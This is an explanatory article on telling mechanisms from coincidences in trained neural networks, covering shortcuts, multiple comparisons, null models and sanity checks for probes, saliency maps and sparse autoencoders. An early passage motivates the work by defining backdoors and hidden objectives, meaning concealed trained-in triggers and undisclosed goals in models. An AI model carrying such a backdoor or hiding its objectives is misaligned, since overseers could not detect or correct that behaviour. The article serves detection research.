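# Telling mechanisms from coincidences in trained neural networks

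## What separates a mechanism from a coincidence in a trained network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers chosen by an automated training procedure, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Because nobody specifies how the finished network will do its job, researchers study it much as biologists study an organism. They watch what it does, look inside and try to work out which parts do what. This field is called mechanistic interpretability.

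Studies of trained networks find many regularities, which are patterns in a network's outputs or internal activity that hold across a set of inputs. Some regularities come from a mechanism, a set of parts whose organised activity produces the pattern, so that changing the parts changes the pattern in predictable ways. Others are coincidences, which hold in the cases someone examined although nothing in the network works to produce them. Only a mechanism gives good reason to expect the pattern to continue. This matters most where ordinary tests are likely to miss dangerous behaviour, as with backdoors and hidden objectives. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a model and that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour across situations and that the model does not reveal.

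In an invented example that we will use throughout, a tester asks a language model (a network that produces text) several hundred yes-or-no questions. The model answers "yes" to about half of them, but to all twelve of the questions that contain the digit 7. The tester wants to know whether this pattern is a fact about the model or only about those twelve questions.

### The parts of a network

A network's weights are the numbers set during training. The network applies them in a series of steps, called layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next. The numbers each layer produces are called activations, and they vary with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as a recursion in which a(0) is the input x and layer l computes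 a(l) = f_l(a(l−1)). The activation of the last layer, a(L), is the output. A researcher can record every one of these values for every answer, but interpreting them is hard.

Training shows the network an example and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps many times. The loss usually depends only on outputs, so training can reinforce any internal arrangement that lowers it. Kästner and Crook point out in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that during training, components take on specialised roles that programmers do not usually anticipate.

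Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain two main kinds of parts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, for example from a digit in the middle of a question to the end, where the model forms its answer. MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons work on one position at a time. Each takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a signal that depends on that sum.

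Researchers often describe what these parts carry as features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature, at a first pass, as a correspondence between something inside the model and some outside condition that the model uses in a task. Early work on image classifiers suggested that single neurons stood for attributes such as "red" or "vertical edge". In larger networks, single neurons often don't match single attributes, and many researchers now think that a feature is a direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, but unrelated features then overlap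 a little.

Five tools recur in this research:

- A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off a network's activations.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.
- Ablation replaces the output of a part with an uninformative value, such as its average, to see what changes.
- Activation patching replaces an activation on one input with the activation from another input.
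- A circuit is a subset of parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour, and its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour when it runs on its own.

These tools support claims of different strength. Joshi and colleagues sort the claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung covers associations (whether A goes together with B), the next covers interventions (whether changing A changes B), and the top covers counterfactuals (whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input). Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. For example, an accurate probe shows that a researcher can read a model's refusal of harmful requests off a certain layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that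 influences both that layer and the refusals. If changing the activations leads to more refusals, that shows a causal effect, but only under the conditions tested, and it leaves open whether this is the whole refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which a probe was accurate but pushing activations along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour.

### Regularities that support "what if" claims

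Philosophers faced the same problem long before neural networks, when they asked what makes a true generalisation a law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares the generalisation that every sphere of gold is less than a mile across with the same generalisation about uranium. Both are presumably true everywhere and always, but the one about gold is an accident, since nothing prevents a larger sphere. A mile-wide ball of uranium would exceed the critical mass at which a nuclear chain reaction starts. The uranium generalisation, unlike the gold one, therefore supports a claim about what would happen if someone tried to build such a sphere. The gold example shows that a pattern can hold without exception and still be accidental.

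Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, turns this contrast into something closer to an experimental test. In his account, a relationship is explanatory if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the things it relates. We can then use it to work out what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose every coin in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day is a dime. That generalisation would still hold if the position of Mars or the leadership of China changed, but not if someone put a penny in the pocket, because the penny would not become a dime. Similarly, a barometer falls before storms because air pressure drives both. If a random number generator chose the reading and a nail through the dial held it there, the correlation with storms would break down.

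A change counts as an intervention only if it affects the outcome solely through the factor under study and isn't correlated with other causes of the outcome. If the tester changes "Is 17 a prime number?" to "Is 18 a prime number?", the correct answer changes along with the digit, so a "no" from the model doesn't show that the digit influenced it. A better test puts the digit where it doesn't affect the correct answer, as in "Question 7: is Lisbon in Spain?" and "Question 8: is Lisbon in Spain?" If the model says "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, and does the same with other questions, the digit is affecting its answers.

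Woodward also holds that this stability comes in degrees. A generalisation can have exceptions or hold only within a limited range and still explain what happens inside that range. This view suits trained networks, where a mechanism that works for English questions may well fail for French ones.

### Mechanisms as organised parts

Stability under intervention shows that a pattern has a causal basis, but not what that basis is. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes", a definition that philosophers of science still use as a starting point. In DNA replication, one of the paper's biological examples, the double helix unwinds, the exposed bases bond with complementary ones, and after several more stages there are two helices. The paper argues that the regularities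 of such a process are not accidental and support "what if" claims. For example, if a certain base in the DNA were different and protein synthesis ran as usual, the resulting protein would bind more tightly.

Williams and colleagues draw a mechanism as A → B → C and emphasize the arrows, which stand for activities. A missing arrow is a gap in the explanation. The tester with the twelve questions has a 7 going in and a "yes" coming out, but no steps in between. A full account might be that a group of MLP neurons in an early layer responds to the digit 7 at its position, an attention head in a later layer carries that signal to the last position, and further neurons there raise the score of the word "yes". The tester can check each step separately, and together the steps explain how the regularity comes about. Williams and colleagues think this is what separates a mechanistic explanation from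 a mere description of a regularity.

Craver later proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* states that the object must be a part of the whole and that the two must be mutually manipulable, so intervening on either one must change what the other does. The supposed digit neurons can be tested with two experiments: switching them off should end the run of "yes" answers, and putting a 7 into a question should make them respond. A part that passes only the second experiment may register the digit without influencing the answer. Baumgartner and Casini objected in 2017 that nobody can manipulate a whole and its part independently, as an ideal intervention requires. Their objection counts against mutual manipulability as a definition, but the two experiments remain informative.

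How much organisation a mechanism needs is less settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many philosophers have adopted, in which a mechanism is a set of parts whose organised actions and interactions produce some phenomenon. This definition doesn't require a mechanism to serve a function or to work regularly, so it includes mechanisms that work only once. It does require organisation, which distinguishes a mechanism from an aggregate, whose properties are simple sums of its parts' properties. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, uses a stricter definition by Bechtel and Abrahamsen that requires a mechanism to perform a function. The minimal definition is safer for trained networks, because training lowers a loss without assigning functions.

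Knowing how a network is organised helps predict its behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that when they stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem, and a method that only highlights the label as important does not explain it. The researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. These neurons explain the error and give reason to expect similar errors with other misleadingly labelled objects.

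### Three kinds of coincidence

A network is a fixed calculation, so every "yes" it gives has a cause. The pattern in the twelve answers is a coincidence if the digit is not their common cause. This can happen in several ways, which need different remedies.

The simplest kind of coincidence is an accident of the inputs tested. Perhaps the twelve questions include "Is 17 a prime number?" and "Does a week have 7 days?", and "yes" happens to be the right answer to all of them. The model gets them right by whatever means it uses for arithmetic and the calendar. It may also have memorised a few, meaning that its behaviour on those questions depends on their having been in the training data. Real mechanisms produce the answers, but none of them links 7 to "yes", and a different set of questions would break the pattern.

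Coincidences can also come from the analyst's own method. If the model's answers were like coin tosses, the chance of twelve "yes" answers in a row would be 1 in 4,096. But if the tester found the digit 7 by having a computer search 4,096 candidate patterns (other digits, single words, punctuation marks, question lengths), each fitting a dozen questions, she should expect about one of them to show an unbroken run of "yes" by luck alone. Tools that look inside the network carry the same risk, but it is harder to see. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a simple probe can separate almost any twelve points into two groups, however the tester labels them, so a perfect score on twelve questions is not evidence about the network. Joshi and colleagues note that methods for scoring verbal explanations of features can give high scores even to random structure.

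The third kind of accident is in the weights themselves, and it is the hardest to recognise because the pattern is real. Two directions picked at random in a space of 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 3 per cent (one divided by the square root of 1,000). In a network with superposition, the direction for the digit 7 will overlap slightly with the directions of hundreds of unrelated features, each of which has a small effect on the score of "yes". By chance, these effects may add up to a push towards "yes" for 7, or towards "no" for 4. Such a push appears on new questions too. A second network, trained in the same way from a different random starting point, would probably lack the push or have it for another digit.

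The push towards "yes" resembles the gold spheres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there may be no enormous gold spheres because the universe contains so little gold, so the generalisation is explained by initial conditions but is still not a law. The push likewise comes from the random numbers from which training started. By Woodward's standard it is partly causal, since changing the digit alters the answer. But it lacks the organisation that the minimal definition requires, because it is a sum of side effects from parts that do other work. The difference between this and a mechanism is therefore one of degree. If most of the push came from a single strong overlap, it would be just as accurate to call it a small unintended mechanism. It is an open question whether a truly striking regularity can arise in this way, with no reason that anyone could find. The no-coincidence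 principle is a conjecture that it cannot.

### Shortcuts

Suppose instead that the training text included a quiz book in which most questions with a 7 had the answer "yes". A path from the digit to "yes" would then have lowered the loss, so training could have built one. Such a path is a shortcut, which is a real mechanism that tracks an accidental correlation in the training data. Shortcuts are easy to mistake for coincidences because the correlations they track are accidental.

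Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a model on images from NIH and Mount Sinai and measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.931 on new patients from NIH and Mount Sinai, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

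Much of the difference lay in where the images came from. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2 per cent of those from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the combined test. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time for NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped, but most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital without them. On images from a single hospital, where knowing the source doesn't help, the pneumonia network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

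The most convincing part of the study is an experiment on the training data. Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5 per cent of patients overall. They varied only each hospital system's share of the cases. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the two training systems and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training systems and 0.641 in Indiana. As the hospital system became a better predictor of pneumonia, the network relied on it more and did worse elsewhere.

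Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough (the 95 per cent interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730). No one identified the parts of the network that link hospital to diagnosis, so the evidence for a mechanism is how behaviour changed with the training data. This is strong evidence that the shortcut exists, but weak evidence of how it works. The pattern has appeared again since. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites work by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee on COVID-19 detectors that seemed accurate but relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals.

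### What each account predicts for the digit 7

The tester now has four explanations of her twelve answers, and they disagree about experiments that she can run.

| Explanation | New questions containing a 7 | Same question, only the digit changed | Intervention inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut from 7 to "yes" | "Yes" nearly always, even where "no" is right | "Yes" often gives way to the model's usual answer | Cutting the path ends the habit and leaves other answers alone; patching the digit signal into a question without a 7 produces "yes" |
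| Accident of the inputs | Mostly right answers, so a mix of "yes" and "no" | No change, as long as the right answer stays the same | No part matters for questions with a 7 in particular |
| Artefact of the search | "Yes" about half the time | No consistent change | Effects no larger than for any other digit |
| Accident of the weights | Somewhat more "yes" than usual | The extra "yes" answers vanish, or their number changes | Many parts each contribute a little, and removing any of them disturbs other behaviour |

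New questions whose right answer is "no" are the easiest and most informative test. If the model says "yes" to twelve of them, the odds against that happening by luck are again at least 4,096 to 1, and this time the tester has looked at one pattern instead of thousands. Such experiments need no access to the inside of the network. Williams and colleagues defend them on the ground that carefully designed tests of odd cases and breakdowns can narrow down the possible mechanisms before anyone looks at a neuron. It is harder to tell a weak shortcut from an accident of the weights by behaviour alone, because both produce extra "yes" answers that depend on the digit, and only the last column distinguishes them.

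### Four marks of a mechanism

A regularity that comes from a mechanism holds on new inputs, responds to intervention, is stronger than a null model predicts, and has a description shorter than a list of its cases. None of these signs is decisive alone.

New inputs have to differ from the training data in the right respect. The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on patients it had never seen, but they came from the same two hospital systems as the training patients, so the score hid the problem. When a regularity holds on new inputs from the same source, we can rule out an accident of the sample, but we still don't know which mechanism produces it.

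Intervention is stronger evidence, but it is limited by which interventions have been tried. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, two explanations of a network may agree on every experiment run so far. An explanation is identifiable when it is the only one that fits the available evidence, and a single successful ablation rarely establishes this.

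A null model is a comparison system known to lack the proposed mechanism, such as a network with random weights. It supplies the score that a finding has to beat. The rule that ranked patients by hospital is a null model because it has no access to the lungs. The network's score of 0.931 looks much less impressive compared with that rule's 0.861 than with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Short description is the mark with the longest history. The philosopher David Lewis held that the laws of nature are the generalisations in the summary of all the facts that best balances simplicity and strength. A standing objection, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that simplicity depends on the language of the summary. Information theory makes the idea more exact by counting bits once a language is fixed. Under the principle of minimum description length, the best model M of data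 D minimises L(M) + L(D | M), the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies this principle to SAEs and states the idea behind it, that the more regularity a model captures, the shorter the description of the data.

In the digit example, writing down the twelve yes-or-no answers takes 12 bits. Picking out one pattern from 4,096 candidates also takes 12 bits, because 2 to the power of 12 is 4,096. The rule "7 means yes" therefore saves nothing over the list, which agrees with the earlier conclusion that a search of this size should turn up one such pattern by luck. If the model also answers "yes" to 200 further questions with a 7, the list grows to 212 bits and the rule stays at 12. Even with a few exceptions, which take roughly 8 bits each to identify, the rule would still be much shorter than the list.

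A short description of a network is worthless if it is wrong, so *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) separates an explanation's complexity from how much correction it needs to match what the model does. It looks for the least complex explanation whose faithfulness stays above a fixed minimum. It can set this minimum because researchers have the complete network and don't have to infer it from noisy data.

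Compact proofs give researchers a way to measure how good an explanation of a network is. A researcher turns the explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some figure. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a good explanation gives a figure close to the true accuracy and a proof that a computer can check with little work, though these two aims conflict. If the explanation captures nothing, the proof comes close to checking every input in turn. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on proofs that replace one matrix in the model's calculation with a simpler approximation. Closer approximations gave higher guaranteed accuracy, even among proofs of the same length.

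## Can a method find an explanation where there is none?

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analysis methods of the time identified parts of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. A dead brain can't respond to photographs, so this result must have come from the analysis itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) retells the experiment because methods for studying neural networks can go wrong in a similar way. The equivalent test for a network is to run the whole analysis on a system that lacks the relevant mechanism and see whether it still produces an explanation.

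### Testing many patterns at once

The salmon result came from testing many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers often accept results with a p-value below 0.05. When there is no real effect, about one in twenty tests meets this threshold, so if someone tests 1,000 patterns and none is real, about 50 will pass.

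The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00005, and the chance of even one false find is at most 5 per cent. This misses many weak but real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead limits the average share of false finds among the accepted patterns to a chosen level q, if the tests are independent. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, and accepts the first k patterns.

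In the digit example, the run of twelve "yes" answers has a p-value of 1/4,096. If it came from the search of 4,096 patterns, the Bonferroni threshold is twenty times smaller than that, so the digit 7 fails. It also fails Benjamini-Hochberg if it is the only pattern with such a run. But if twenty patterns each had an unbroken run, all twenty would pass Benjamini-Hochberg with q = 0.05, because 20 × 0.05/4,096 is exactly 1/4,096. This is reasonable, since chance alone would produce only about one such run.

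### A language model with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. In each layer, they found the directions along which the activations varied most, and tested whether position along each direction correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they expect that these weak correlations would not be significant after a correction. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences outside its training data.

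The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still carries information about its input. Each word enters the network as a vector, called its embedding, and the fixed random layers always transform the same input in the same way. The word "terrible" therefore has a fairly consistent effect on the network's activations, which a probe can learn to recognise. The information about sentiment comes from the text, and the random layers do not destroy it.

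A better test compares the trained network with many random ones. The researchers run the same analysis on B random networks and count how many, n, score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is (1 + n)/(B + 1). With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them scores as well as the trained network.

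The researchers applied this test to probes for sentiment, using 1,000 sentences and 100 random versions of BERT. The probe did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but they could not statistically distinguish its score from the random networks' scores on any layer. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still carry this information, since much of it is already in the embeddings and survives passing through random layers.

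A third experiment had a more positive result. The researchers trained probes on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. As a baseline, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the layers above them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, and probes after the random layers explained about 38 per cent. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than the random baseline in the early layers and clearly better by the final ones. So the model's layers do learn something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

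*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result varies with the sample, the random starting point or the settings, or the researcher has not corrected for multiple comparisons.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the kind allowed fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
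- Mismatch between measure and claim: for example, a researcher shows that a probe can read sentiment from a network and concludes that the network computes it.

The correlations in random BERT are an example of estimation error, and treating the probe's success as evidence of a mechanism would be an example of mismatch. Statistical corrections address estimation error, and null models address much of the mismatch problem. Neither helps much with non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems.

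### Saliency maps, probes and neurons

Researchers ran tests of this kind long before anyone compared them to the salmon. A saliency map is meant to show which parts of an image mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same even after every layer had been randomized. Simple gradients and ordinary GradCAM passed the test. The maps that failed had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but an edge detector, which needs no trained model, produced very similar pictures.

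In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in each image, much as it would for a network that had learned to recognise digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight test depends on the images. When an image contains one object, an outline of that object looks right whatever the classifier is doing. The researchers therefore built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object in these images and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed. A method can therefore fail a null test because the test data cannot reveal a difference.

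Probes can also mislead because a probe is itself a trained model and may learn the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. They invented a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

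| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP (small neural network) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP limited to 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good if judged by accuracy alone, but the ordinary MLP did almost as well on meaningless tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

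*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the design of this one. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore just to memorise each word's tag, and the task doesn't much resemble language.

One answer to this objection is to design the control around the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The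 real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another. Control tasks remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

A trained network can produce illusions too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and Yuan (2021) found that individual neurons in BERT's final layer seemed to have clear meanings when the researchers looked at sentences from one dataset, but the patterns were not consistent across datasets. They trace the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the fact that any collection of text covers only a small part of the possible sentences. They recommend repeating the analysis on several datasets. Comparing BERT with a random network would be the wrong check for this illusion.

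### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

SAEs produce far more candidate features than a person can inspect, often tens of thousands for a single layer, so researchers automate the inspection. One language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description, such as "expressions of time". The same model or another one then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's automated interpretability score.

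Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. Some versions had all their weights randomised, another kept the trained embeddings, and another used the models' actual weights from before training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every word, so that no word had a consistent embedding.

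In the largest model, the interpretability scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The SAEs also often reconstructed both networks' activations with similar accuracy. The trained network had a clearer advantage among the smaller models. Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies of a one-layer transformer and of chess models in which trained networks did better.

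The high scores for random networks make sense if their features respond to only a few specific words. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe accurately, whether or not the network was trained. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, as would be expected if later features are more abstract. In random networks, features tended to stay tied to one or a few words. Unlike the interpretability score, this measure distinguished trained networks from random ones.

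An SAE can also find structure after random layers because those layers can preserve structure already in their input. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few active features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE may still recover them. In small experiments, random layers that also included a non-linear step seemed to make activations sparser than their inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

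Their claim is limited to the scores. They don't deny that SAEs capture more from trained networks than from random ones, and evidence from a set of SAE benchmarks suggests that SAEs do. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs for Pythia-1B before and after training. The SAEs for the trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability, but far higher on sparse probing, which tests whether one feature or a handful can identify a concept such as a profession or a programming language. They also scored clearly higher on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting a few features stops a classifier from relying on, for example, gender when it should predict profession.

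The random model scored better than the trained model on a third measure, targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether deleting the features for one concept leaves other concepts intact. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the measure compares changes in probe accuracy and the random model's probes started with lower accuracy. Probes that read the activations directly, without an SAE, reached 94 per cent accuracy on the trained model and 84 per cent on the random one. Training improved accuracy, but a researcher who saw only the 84 per cent might well have taken it as evidence of learned concepts.

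A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concludes that researchers should not use spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation to evaluate SAEs, at least in their standard settings. It finds a variant of sparse probing the most reliable of the measures it tested. Setting those two measures aside removes one of the trained model's wins and its only clear loss. Sparse probing is then the best evidence in the reply to Heap and colleagues.

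### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which features are active, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the original activation. One baseline fixes the decoder's directions at random values, and another does the same for the encoder. In a third, the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and may move during training, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

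On automated interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The table gives the other results for BatchTopK, one type of SAE, on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing uses only the most relevant feature for each concept, and guessing would score 0.50. In the editing test, researchers swap features to make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan while still associating it with the French language.

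| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarize these results by comparing the trained SAE with the best baseline on each measure, which scored 0.79 for reconstruction, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing. This makes the baselines look slightly better than they are, since no single one does so well on all three. Across three layers of two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so those that found no significant difference may have missed a real one.

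The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, so one that starts at right angles to a real feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder's good scores therefore don't show that learned directions are unnecessary. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner null model, and it does much worse on reconstruction and editing.

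However, it does almost as well on probing, probably because of multiple comparisons. The SAE has 73,728 features, and the test picks the one that best matches each concept. With so many to choose from, some will match by luck.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct target for how many should be active. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of SAE reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common,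 TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one. The artificial task may be harder than the real one in one respect, because random directions in 100 dimensions overlap by about 10 per cent. Still, the artificial task shows that an SAE can rebuild activations well from the wrong parts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE report its margin over the frozen baselines on each measure.

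### Knockoffs

A researcher who searches an SAE for features related to sentiment faces the salmon problem again, and it is harder here because many features are correlated with one another. Barber and Candès introduced a method for such cases in 2015, and Enkhbayar applied it to SAEs in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025). The method generates a fake feature, called a knockoff, for every real one. Swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the overall statistical pattern of the features unchanged, and the knockoffs must carry no information about the labels beyond what the real features contain.

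A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the real and fake features together. Each feature j gets the score W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|, where β_j is the weight that the classifier gives to the feature and β̃_j the weight it gives to the knockoff. If a feature tells us nothing further about the label, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with scores of −t or below therefore provides an estimate of how many useless features have scores of t or above. The method picks the smallest threshold t at which

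(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features from a 32,768-feature SAE trained on Pythia-70M and tested them against the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or below.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and that the rest do not. The second claim is too strong, because a feature with a weak signal can miss the threshold. The guarantee limits the average share of false finds over many repetitions, so more than 10 per cent of these 129 could be false. It also depends on knockoffs that match the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which fits SAE features only roughly because most SAE features are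 zero most of the time.

Knockoffs also only test for association. In a network with random weights, a feature that responds to "terrible" would be active mainly in negative reviews, and the method could rightly select it. The association is real, but it comes from how people write film reviews.

### Choosing a null model

Each of these comparisons removes something different, so each answers a different question.

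| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Could the method get this score from labels that mean nothing? |
| Control task | Could the probe get this score by memorising words or positions? |
| Random weights throughout | Did training contribute anything? |
| Trained embeddings with random layers above them | Did the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One layer randomised | Does the finding depend on what that layer learned? |
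| The same network partway through training | How much training does the finding need? |
| SAE with frozen parts | Does the score depend on what those parts of the SAE learned? |
| Knockoff features | Does this feature say anything about the label that the others don't? |

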